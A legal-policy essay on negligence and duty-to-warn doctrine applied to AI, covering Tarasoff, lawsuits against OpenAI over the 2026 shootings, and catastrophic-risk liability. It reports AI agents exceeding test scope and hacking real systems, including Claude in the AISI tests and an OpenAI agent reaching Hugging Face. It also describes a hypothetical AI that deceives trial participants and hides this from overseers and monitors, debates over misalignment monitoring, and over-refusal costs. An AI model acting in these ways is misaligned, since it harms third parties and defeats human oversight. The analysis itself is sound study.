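The Supreme Court of California held that the relationship between therapist and patient was enough to create a duty. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. The court rejected the claim against the police, who had no such relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

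The American Psychiatric Association had told the court that therapists cannot predict violence reliably and predict it far too often. Justice Mathew Tobriner, writing for the majority, answered that a therapist would not be negligent merely because a prediction turned out to be wrong, and that the risk of unnecessary warnings was "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims".

Justice William Clark dissented. He thought patients would stop confiding in therapists, and that therapists would lock up harmless people to protect themselves, so the duty would cause more violence than it prevented. Justice Stanley Mosk accepted a duty where a therapist had predicted violence, but not where the therapist "should have" predicted it, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for making such predictions.

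Joseph Livermore and colleagues had shown in 1968 how many false alarms to expect when predicting who will kill. If one person in 1,000 will kill, and a test is right about 95% of killers and 95% of everyone else, testing 100,000 people identifies 95 killers and wrongly accuses 4,995 others, or about 53 for each killer. If a killing does $10m of harm and each correct warning prevents one, warnings are worthwhile as long as a false one costs less than about $190,000. If only one correct warning in ten prevents a killing, the limit falls to about $19,000. A phone call to a potential victim would probably cost less than either limit, but weeks of wrongful detention might exceed the lower one. Tobriner could therefore have been right about warnings but wrong about detention, though he gave no estimate of how many unnecessary warnings the duty would cause.

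The case settled, so no jury decided whether the therapists had been careless. In 1985 California's legislature limited the duty to serious threats a patient makes to the therapist against a reasonably identifiable victim. The statute also protected therapists who made reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. This made a warning the safest choice for the therapist, even where closer treatment might have protected the victim better.

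Griffin Edwards (2014) compared states before and after they adopted mandatory duties to warn and found that the duties increased homicides by about 5%. That would support Clark, but the effect seems large given that psychotherapy patients commit only a small share of homicides. States also did not adopt these laws at random, so something else may explain part of the rise.

English courts have been more reluctant to impose this duty. In *Palmer v Tees Health Authority* (1999), the Court of Appeal rejected a claim over a psychiatric patient who had murdered a child, because nobody could have identified her as the victim beforehand. In *ABC v St George's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2020), a man with Huntington's disease, which is inherited, refused to let doctors tell his pregnant daughter. The High Court held that the doctors owed her a duty to weigh her interest in knowing against his interest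 in confidentiality, and that they had not breached it. A duty to weigh both interests gives a professional less reason to disclose everything than a duty that only the uninformed person can enforce.

### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but did not tell the police. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that families, survivors, the province and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits in California.

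OpenAI accepts some of the basic facts. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it. Staff banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", which the company required before it would contact the police. Van Rootselaar later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

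The claimants also allege that two employees who reviewed the account believed she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders rejected such a recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If so, the case resembles *Tarasoff*, in which Moore's superior overruled him. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true or whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

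One claimant, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on the California rule for psychotherapists and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The licensing point fits the wording of the California statute but does not fully answer the reasoning in *Tarasoff*, which depended on a relationship with a dangerous person. OpenAI could read Van Rootselaar's messages and close her account, but it had never examined her and has hundreds of millions of users. The First Amendment argument seems stronger against claims about what ChatGPT told her than against the claim that staff should have called the police.

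IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese report on the unsealed court papers, cites OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT refused her related questions more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI answer the claim that ChatGPT assisted her, but are less useful against the claim that OpenAI should have noticed the danger, since 1,800 refusals are themselves a warning sign. OpenAI also says that after a series of safety responses she complained about the new model, said she would use other AI tools and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. Refusals may send dangerous users to other tools, as they do harmless users.

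OpenAI's later policy change may suggest a narrower claim. O'Leary wrote that over the previous several months the company had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time, and that it would now refer the same account to the police. If the change came before the shooting, the claimants could ask why OpenAI did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. A court could estimate how many accounts such a review would have covered and how many people it would have wrongly reported, which would be much harder for a general duty to report worrying conversations.

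### Florida State and other lawsuits

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. One victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor filed another federal lawsuit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss a claim over the shooting, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

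OpenAI can hardly make the first of those arguments in the same way about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had read the conversations. This difference could discourage monitoring, because if a company is liable only for dangers its reviewers saw, it can reduce its liability by employing fewer reviewers. The words "should have" in *Tarasoff*, which Mosk wanted to remove, partly prevent this by extending liability to a therapist who carelessly failed to notice a danger.

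In a third lawsuit, a woman using the name Doe alleges that ChatGPT helped a man stalk her. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*, she claims that OpenAI's system flagged his account over "mass casualty weapons", and that the company suspended it but restored it after a human review. She says she later sent OpenAI evidence of the abuse and heard nothing more after it promised to investigate. If a company can be sued over every suspension it lifts, its reviewers have a reason to leave harmless users suspended too.

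Cases about self-harm more often concern what the chatbot said. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself after ChatGPT allegedly led him into conversations that convinced him death was freedom. A developer could respond by training the chatbot to stop discussing death with anyone who seems sad, but that would also cut off people the conversation was helping.

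### When does OpenAI call the police?

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the current threshold. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and the company notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal bans. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI does not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

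"Imminent and credible" doesn't specify a probability, so two reviewers could agree that a user has a 5% chance of attacking someone and disagree about whether to report him. OpenAI is still more open than some rivals. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's blog post, says that Anthropic reported two conversations to the police within six weeks without having published a threshold.

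OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for an earlier quarter and did not say how many referrals led to charges. Individual cases show both the value and the risk of reporting:

- In Florida, a man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI told the FBI, and the police found that he had also been harassing her. He pleaded guilty to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, as IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports.
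- In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days over messages about killing his son and attacking police officers. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

Companies report far more when the law requires it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Federal law penalises companies that knowingly fail to report such material and largely protects companies that report it. Illegal images are also easier to recognise than a plan to kill, so the law explains only part of the difference in reporting between the two. Image checks can still lead to mistaken reports. In 2021 Google reported a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google kept his account closed.

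Flagging more conversations can also cause reviewers to miss more of the urgent ones. A very small team at OpenAI was already unable to keep up with disturbing conversations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. If fear of lawsuits doubled the number of flags but not the number of reviewers, the most urgent cases would wait longer for review.

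Since the lawsuits began, OpenAI has also restricted ChatGPT's answers. In October 2026 it announced that all users would get less detail about past mass attacks, and that teenagers would lose practical information about weapons even if they showed no sign of violent intent. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, notes that some of the limits apply to users of any age. The lawsuits may not be the reason, since the company was also under pressure from governments and the public. Whatever the reason, a history student who gets a vaguer answer is unlikely to sue.

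### Counting failures without counting the fallback

Regulators can create the same bias by publishing the wrong statistic. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, considers an AI system that has become less reliable and that its operator could replace with a fallback, such as a human team. The system fails at rate p₁, and the fallback fails at a lower rate, p_f, but costs an extra f per task. Costs are in units of the harm from one failure. Over T tasks, withdrawing the system prevents (p₁ − p_f) × T failures and costs f × T. It is therefore worthwhile only if

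f < p₁ − p_f

A metric that counts only failures leaves out the cost of replacing an AI system, so it favours withdrawing the system whenever the alternative fails less often. Suppose software misses 20 bleeds in 10,000 scans, and specialists reading every scan would miss 10. If each miss causes $100,000 of harm, the specialists would prevent $1m of harm, or $100 per scan. The metric would favour them whether they cost an extra $50 or $500 per scan, because misses fall by half either way. But at $500, the hospital would spend an extra $5m to prevent $1m of harm.

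In a simulation, deVadoss raised a system's failure rate from 2% to 20% partway through 2,000 tasks. Average failures fell from 219.9 to 40.6 with a switch to a fallback with a 1% failure rate once a monitor detected the change. The switch reduced the total loss if the fallback added 0.15 per task to that loss, but increased it if the fallback added 0.20. This result follows from the algebra, so it does not depend on the synthetic data.

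The proof assumes that the fallback fails less often than the system. If the fallback fails more often, a regulator that counted only the AI system's own failures could make a worse mistake. In the earlier example, AI drivers caused 1 injury per million miles and human drivers caused 4. Taking the AI cars off the road would eliminate injuries caused by AI but add a net three injuries for every million miles that people drove instead.

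### Making false alarms count

deVadoss would require companies to disclose how often they use the fallback and what it costs. Courts could do something similar without a new statute, by asking how many more false alarms a lower threshold would have caused. A developer should have to produce those figures if it wants to rely on them.

For chatbots, someone has to collect the figures first. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of chats it ends automatically. OpenAI could also have independent reviewers check a sample of refusals, and publish how many bans it reversed on appeal. The accuracy of police referrals will remain harder to measure, because if the police intervene and no attack follows, nobody can be sure one would have happened.

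Claims for wrongful flagging would make companies pay for more of their false alarms. In the scan example, a hospital that paid for every error of both kinds would choose A. Few patients would sue over $1,800, though, so a statute would have to set a fixed payment that they could collect without a lawsuit. Such payments could also overcorrect, because a hospital that paid for every false alarm but only for careless misses would raise its threshold as high as negligence law allowed. Compensating users for refused questions would be even harder, because they usually have no right to an answer and can rarely prove a loss.

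Someone who spends 54 days in custody because of a mistaken report has lost enough to justify a lawsuit. But the law already protects most people who contact the police. California, for example, generally allows a claim over a false crime report only if the person who made it knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

Broad immunity for good-faith reports would therefore add little protection in California, and it could make the bias worse. If a company may have to pay millions for staying silent and nothing for reporting an innocent person, it will report nearly everyone its systems flag. Immunity would work better if it covered careful decisions not to report as well as careful decisions to report. A company could qualify by having a trained person read the conversation in context, apply published criteria and record the reasons for the decision. It would lose the protection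 if it ignored its own reviewers without a good reason or sent the police a misleading extract.

This is close to what *Tarasoff* required of therapists, who could be wrong about a patient as long as they used reasonable professional judgement. Under such a rule, the Tumbler Ridge claims would depend heavily on whether OpenAI's leaders overruled the two reviewers and, if so, what reasons they gave at the time.

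## Can reasonable care govern rare and catastrophic AI risks?

The shooting lawsuits against OpenAI have claimants who can sue and a defendant that can pay. An AI catastrophe, such as a terrorist using a chatbot to make a biological weapon or an AI agent disabling a country's power grid, might leave no one able to sue and no one able to pay. No such disaster has happened yet, so a court would also have no error rate to examine.

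### A hundredfold disagreement

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of harm, equivalent to 100,000 deaths valued at $10m each. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one each year, the expected harm is $100m a year, and the Hand formula justifies spending up to that much to eliminate the risk. If the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, the formula justifies spending only up to $1m a year.

The table shows what a safeguard that halved the risk would be worth.

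| Annual chance of catastrophe | Expected harm per year | Value of halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100m | $50m |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10m | $5m |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $1m | $0.5m |

If the safeguard costs $20m a year, a developer that leaves it out is in breach only if the annual chance of a catastrophe is above 1 in 25,000. Two experts could disagree a hundredfold about that chance, and the outcome of the case would depend on which of them was right. In the brain-scan example, by contrast, they could disagree tenfold about the cost of a false alarm and still recommend the same setting.

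Courts often judge a risk from past accidents, such as the six or so cricket balls that reached the road in *Bolton v Stone*, but this doesn't work for rare AI catastrophes. A model with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of catastrophe has a 99.97% chance of getting through three years without one, and a model with a 1 in 1,000,000 risk has a 99.9997% chance. Three years without a catastrophe are therefore almost no evidence of which risk a model poses. It would take about 30,000 years without one to cast serious doubt on the higher figure.

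Expert witnesses may not help either, because American federal judges must exclude opinions that don't rest on reliable methods. If neither side's estimate passes that test, the claimant loses, because she has the burden of proof.

If the judge admits both estimates, the court still has to decide how to use them. Suppose it gives the higher estimate a 40% chance of being right and the lower one a 60% chance. Halving the risk is worth $0.5m if the court uses only the more likely estimate, in which case the developer wins, but $20.3m if it averages the two, weighted by those chances, in which case the developer loses. Averaging fits the Hand formula better, but it gives great weight to alarming claims. An expert who put the risk at 1 in 100 would add $100m a year to the expected harm even if the court gave that estimate only a 1% chance of being right.

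Reasonable care is much easier to apply to rare catastrophic risks when precautions are cheap. A $100,000 check is worthwhile if it removes even a 1 in 10,000,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. In *The Wagon Mound No. 2*, the ship's operator lost, even though the fire was very unlikely, because the leak was easy to stop. Negligence law can therefore require a developer to check that a dangerous test is cut off from the internet. It offers much less guidance on whether the developer should delay a model for a year.

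### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's doubts

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the risks from its models as of 15 July. One part covers misalignment, where a model pursues or acts on something its developers did not intend. The report argues that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to limit the harm if it exists. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that these arguments pointed to a "very low" risk, but that Anthropic rated it "low" because it had become less certain.

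The Hand formula requires a numerical probability for each of those ratings. If "very low" meant 1 in 1,000,000 a year and "low" meant 1 in 10,000, the change in rating would raise the justified spending on our $1 trillion risk from $1m to $100m a year.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the misalignment part in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's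 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

For a court, the doubt about methods matters more than the agreement that the risk is "low". Suppose an assessment would come out "low" 90% of the time if the risk were 1 in 1,000,000, and 80% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000. A court that began with even odds between the two figures would end up only 53% confident in the lower one, so the assessment would barely help it choose between them. METR's main reason for agreeing may also not apply to the next model, which may be more capable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk of losing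 control of AI even over a period of months.

More disclosure would help, but perhaps not enough. In November METR looked at the risk from AI automating AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A court could order a developer to show such evidence to the other side, but METR had seen it and found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

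### Was the harm foreseeable?

A claimant doesn't have to show that the developer could have predicted exactly what happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp fell into a manhole that workmen had left unattended, and the explosion badly burned an eight-year-old boy. Nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough.

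AI developers have had plenty of warning about models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which versions of its model Claude did this, all during cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

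The UK's AI Security Institute saw something similar in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The models in both sets of tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its model development in August after an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

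After these incidents, a developer would struggle to persuade a court that a break-in by an AI agent was unforeseeable. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may go further and treat unexpected AI behaviour as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards. But a foreseeable break-in does not make every later disaster foreseeable. If an agent stole a password and a copy of the agent shut down a power grid a month later, lawyers would argue about whether the blackout was the same kind of harm as the theft.

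Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, expect the people behind an autonomous system to try to avoid liability by pointing to its independence. In their example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI sets up other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. The user gave a lawful instruction, and nobody can sue the software. They suggest that courts look at how the system pursues goals and predicts consequences, and at what safeguards it has, as evidence about the people who built and deployed it. The evidence about safeguards is the most useful for negligence, because the developer could have added a missing safeguard and a claimant can estimate what it would have cost.

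In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne raises a different worry, that negligence may be inadequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Careful driving doesn't eliminate car crashes either, and the law leaves many of those losses with the victims, but that is harder to accept when a disaster ruins a city than when a crash breaks someone's leg.

### Running the disaster again

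The claimant must also prove that the missing safeguard would have prevented her harm. This is harder with AI agents because the same agent can behave differently in the same situation. In the British test, for example, the agent took no unsanctioned actions in 34 of the 43 runs.

Suppose experts rerun an agent 100 times and it breaks into a real network in 20 runs. In another 100 runs with the missing safeguard, it breaks in 5 times. The safeguard would have prevented about three-quarters of the break-ins, so it would probably have prevented the one that harmed the claimant, and the claimant wins. If the agent still broke in 12 times with the safeguard, there is only a 40% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the claimant's break-in, so the claimant loses under the ordinary test, even though the developer left out a safeguard that reduces break-ins.

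This experiment requires the old model, good logs and a copy of the original setting. It is easy to rerun a model on a hospital scan, but hard to recreate a month of interactions among thousands of agents and people.

### When a criminal comes between

If a terrorist uses a model to make a weapon, the developer will argue that the terrorist caused the deaths. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer supports that argument. American courts are more willing to hold a defendant liable where the likelihood of a crime is what made its conduct careless. A developer whose safety framework names biological weapons would struggle to claim that it did not foresee the danger.

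The claimant would still have to show that the model made a difference. It made none if the terrorist could have found the same instructions in a library. The case gets harder if someone else altered the model first. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if it released a model's weights and terrorists used a modified version to build a bioweapon. He excludes a longer chain of events, in which Chinese companies learn from Meta's model, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, although the release added to the danger.

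### More harm than money

Suppose a developer could pay at most $50bn before it went bankrupt. A $1 trillion catastrophe with an annual chance of 1 in 10,000 creates $100m of expected harm a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $5m. If it cares only about money, it won't buy a $20m safeguard that would halve the risk, even under strict liability and even if the courts never make a mistake.

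A high share price gives little protection, because the shares would presumably collapse in the disaster too. Weil adds that a large enough disaster might leave no working courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios like these, where compensation is not feasible.

### Weil's proposal: pay for the near miss

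Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after a smaller incident that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them, and hides this from its human overseers and a second AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants seriously ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm.

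Ordinary damages would come to $10m. But suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm is

0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000

so the developer and deployer would pay another $2bn in punitive damages, or $20m for each participant.

The example leaves out how often a warning comes. If only one such deployment in ten ended in a lawsuit, the companies would expect to pay $200m for each deployment, a tenth of the risk they had created. To make up the difference, the award would have to be $20bn:

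punitive award = expected catastrophic harm ÷ chance of a warning incident

If warnings are rarer, each award must be larger, and eventually it too exceeds what the company can pay. At a 1% chance of a warning, the award would be $200bn. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if warnings are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to expect them to be.

Current law would not allow most of this. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, as Weil acknowledges, and an AI developer may have been merely careless. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's would be 200 times. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, a group that would include nearly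 everyone affected by a catastrophe. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples and that legislation could change the rules on recklessness, but a state legislature can't remove a constitutional limit. English courts award punitive damages so rarely that the proposal has little chance there without a statute.

### What would an insurer know?

The other part of Weil's plan is compulsory liability insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if it found an affordable policy or persuaded investors to put up the capital instead. The company would therefore pay for some of the risk immediately, even if its managers were sure that nothing would go wrong. Insurance would also involve an insurer in the decision, who is likely to be more cautious than the managers.

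An insurer would face the same disputed estimates as a court. For $10bn of cover against our catastrophe, the expected annual claim is $1m at the higher estimate and $10,000 at the lower one. Insurers usually price risks from past claims, and here there are none. They also rely on losses in different places being independent, but one fault in a widely used model could produce claims everywhere at once. Some insurers would charge far too much, others would add exclusions, and a few might charge too little to win business.

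The policy would also cover only 1% of a $1 trillion loss, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the danger. Some states, including California and New York, do not let insurance cover punitive damages, so a statute would have to reconcile the punitive damages and insurance in Weil's plan. But an insurer can refuse cover until a developer fixes an obvious weakness, even without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe.

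The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear power plants to carry insurance but caps their liability, which leaves the public with the risk of the largest losses. Weil rejects this approach for AI because, he argues, engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the largest risks because he cares more about deterrence than compensation.

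### A jury's guess about a disaster that didn't happen

The obvious objection to Weil's punitive damages proposal is that the 0.2% is speculation. He replies that any policy to reduce AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury will know more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed.

That is partly right, but people can interpret the same failure very differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the hacking incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that claim. If the misconfiguration explains the incidents, they are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, and a jury might award no punitive damages. If they showed that the model would ignore limits whenever they got in its way, the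 award could be enormous. The logs alone may not be enough to determine which interpretation is right.

Large awards for near misses would also discourage companies from looking for them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. After finding it, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic might have searched less thoroughly if each discovery could have cost it $2bn. California's SB 53 and similar laws require developers to report serious incidents, but developers can report only the incidents they find.

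Companies might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer could train its agents never to upset trial participants without making them any less willing to deceive their overseers. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says the formula should give heavy weight to how closely the small harm is connected to the catastrophic risk. The jury would then have to judge that connection too.

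Finally, liability may arrive too late. No one can sue over a near miss that hurts nobody, and a lawsuit that takes four years may end after the developer has replaced the model several times. Weil answers that companies respond to the liability they expect, not to the verdict, so a legislature should set the rules in advance. That would help with slow courts, but not if a catastrophe happens before the legislature acts.

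### Approval, monitoring and who must prove what

Prior approval requires a developer to get permission before releasing or using a dangerous model, and monitoring means watching what the model does afterwards. Neither depends on a victim, a lawsuit or a solvent defendant.

| Risk | Liability | Prior approval | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a company's network | Strong, because there is a victim with a provable loss | Can require secure testing, but is slow for frequent updates | Can stop the agent early |
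| A terrorist uses a model to make a weapon | Weak if the harm exceeds the developer's assets | Can block release or require safeguards | Fails once people can run their own copies |
| A model behaves well until it can do great harm | Weak without an earlier incident | Only as good as the tests | May catch the first signs in real use |
| Companies cut corners to keep up with rivals | Cannot reach a company that only sped up the race | Can bind every company in one country | Can check whether they keep to agreed limits |

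Markus Anderljung, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Matthew van der Merwe argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until such regulation exists. Weil wants liability to be the main tool, with regulation filling the gaps. He points out that officials know less about these models than the companies do, and that rules can enforce established safety practices but rarely lead companies to discover better ones. Strict liability can do that, as the alignment example showed. He still accepts regulation where liability fails, such as for releases of model weights and attacks by foreign governments' hackers.

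His argument is most convincing for the first row of the table. When the first serious failure could be the last, the law has to rely more on approval, because no later payment can correct the incentive. A regulator would have to cover internal use as well as release, since Anthropic's assessment includes a model more capable than Mythos 5 that the company plans to use only internally.

Monitoring brings back the error tradeoff in an extreme form. Suppose needlessly pausing an agent costs $1,000 and missing a catastrophe costs $1 trillion. Under the threshold formula, the monitor should pause the agent whenever the chance of catastrophe is above about one in a billion. Nobody can estimate a single action's risk that precisely, and an agent paused whenever its risk might be that high would get little done. A developer will probably set the threshold by how many alerts its staff can read. A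 better approach is to require human approval before irreversible actions, because judging whether an action can be undone doesn't require estimating such a small probability.

The largest difference between liability and approval is who bears the burden of proof. In a negligence case, the claimant must prove that a precaution was worth its cost, so the developer wins if nobody knows how large the risk is. Under an approval system, a legislature can require the developer to show that the risk is acceptably low, so the developer cannot release the model while the risk is unknown. METR's view that the evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment would weaken a developer's application for approval, but it would not by itself prove a claimant's negligence case.

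Delaying a model can also harm people. If the model would have helped doctors find a treatment a year earlier, the patients who died that year would never know whom to blame, and the regulator could ignore them, just as a hospital can ignore false alarms that nobody sues over. An approval body should therefore have to publish the harm it expects from each delay, even if that estimate is as rough as its estimate of the risk it is trying to avoid.

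## Can an AI system be trained to act with reasonable care?

Courts and regulators apply reasonable care to the companies behind an AI system, and a claimant can sue only people and companies, not the system itself. Some alignment researchers would also have the system use the standard to guide decisions that no lawyer or engineer will review. The two uses can lead to different judgments of the same event. A developer might train and test an agent carefully, and the agent might still delete a file that any sensible assistant would have asked about first. Another developer might skip testing and, by luck, release an agent that acts carefully.

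### Rane's proposal

AI researchers usually count a model's mistakes. Rane (2024), in *Position*, argued that they should also study what kind of mistakes it makes, and should adopt the reasonable person standard as an explicit research goal. She asks whether a human could understand a mistake, work around it and limit the damage. A legal assistant who cites an out-of-date case makes a mistake that meets this test. But ChatGPT invented cases that two lawyers then cited in a Manhattan court filing, and few lawyers would think to guard against a human assistant inventing cases.

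The law does not lower the standard for people known to be erratic. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man ignored his neighbour's warnings about a haystack, which caught fire and burned the neighbour's property. He argued that he was not intelligent enough to have seen the danger, but the court rejected his defence. Rane concludes that a model's reputation for odd behaviour is no excuse either. She would make the human standard a minimum wherever AI replaces human decisions, but not for programs that play Go or predict protein structures, which are useful because they find solutions people would not.

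Her proposal relies on a distinction between rules and standards. A ban on driving above 25 mph is a rule, and a ban on excessive speed in bad weather is a standard. The rule is easier to check, but it permits 25 mph on ice. The standard covers ice, fog and hazards that legislators did not foresee.

### Legal alignment

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys a wider field built around such ideas. Legal alignment means designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. A diagnostic system, for example, would meet the medical standard of care whether or not the law imposed it on software. Systems could also use lawyers' methods of interpretation to decide what an instruction such as "respect privacy" covers. Agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, offers another model. It requires human agents to stay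 within their authority and sometimes to ask what the other person meant.

The main argument for legal alignment is legitimacy. Companies write most of the principles that steer today's models, with little public input, whereas citizens of a democracy can contest and change the law. This argument is weaker for reasonable care than for a detailed statute, because judges and juries decide much of what reasonable care requires. A developer that tells its model to take reasonable care still has to decide what that means, or let the model decide. Kolt and colleagues treat legal compliance as a minimum, and add that designing a model to follow the law does not absolve the developer of responsibility for harm.

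### Can models predict what people find reasonable?

A model could answer questions about negligence by repeating textbooks. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) therefore took three published experiments in which ordinary people's answers had differed from the textbooks, and reran them on up to eight models. Each scenario was given in a new session, so no answer could influence another. In some sessions the model played a person with a given age, education and politics.

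The law professor Christopher Jaeger ran the negligence experiment, in which 99 participants judged people who had skipped a precaution before an accident. He varied whether 10% or 90% of people took that precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. The table shows how much each change raised the negligence score on a 21-point scale.

| Who judged | Precaution is common | Precaution is worth its cost |
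|---|---|---|
| People | 5.0 | 1.1 (could be chance) |
| Models playing a person | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Models with no role | 8.5 | 6.8 |

Like people, the models gave custom more weight than cost, but they overreacted to both. An agent at work doesn't normally play such a role, so the bottom row is probably the best guide to how it would behave.

In the second experiment, a shop lied to a customer. People thought he had consented more if the lie was about reward points than if it was about whether he was buying a bicycle or a camera, even though they said the points mattered more to him. Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of this paradox, but they rated consent much lower in both cases. In the third experiment, every model, like the public, rated a hidden $2.99 fee as more enforceable than fair. Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at judging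 how much it matters.

That makes them useful to a lawyer who wants to predict what a jury will decide, but a model that copied these judgements would not necessarily take care. People who judge mainly by custom might have excused the lack of radios on the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*. An agent with the same habit might skip an easy backup because most other agents skip it.

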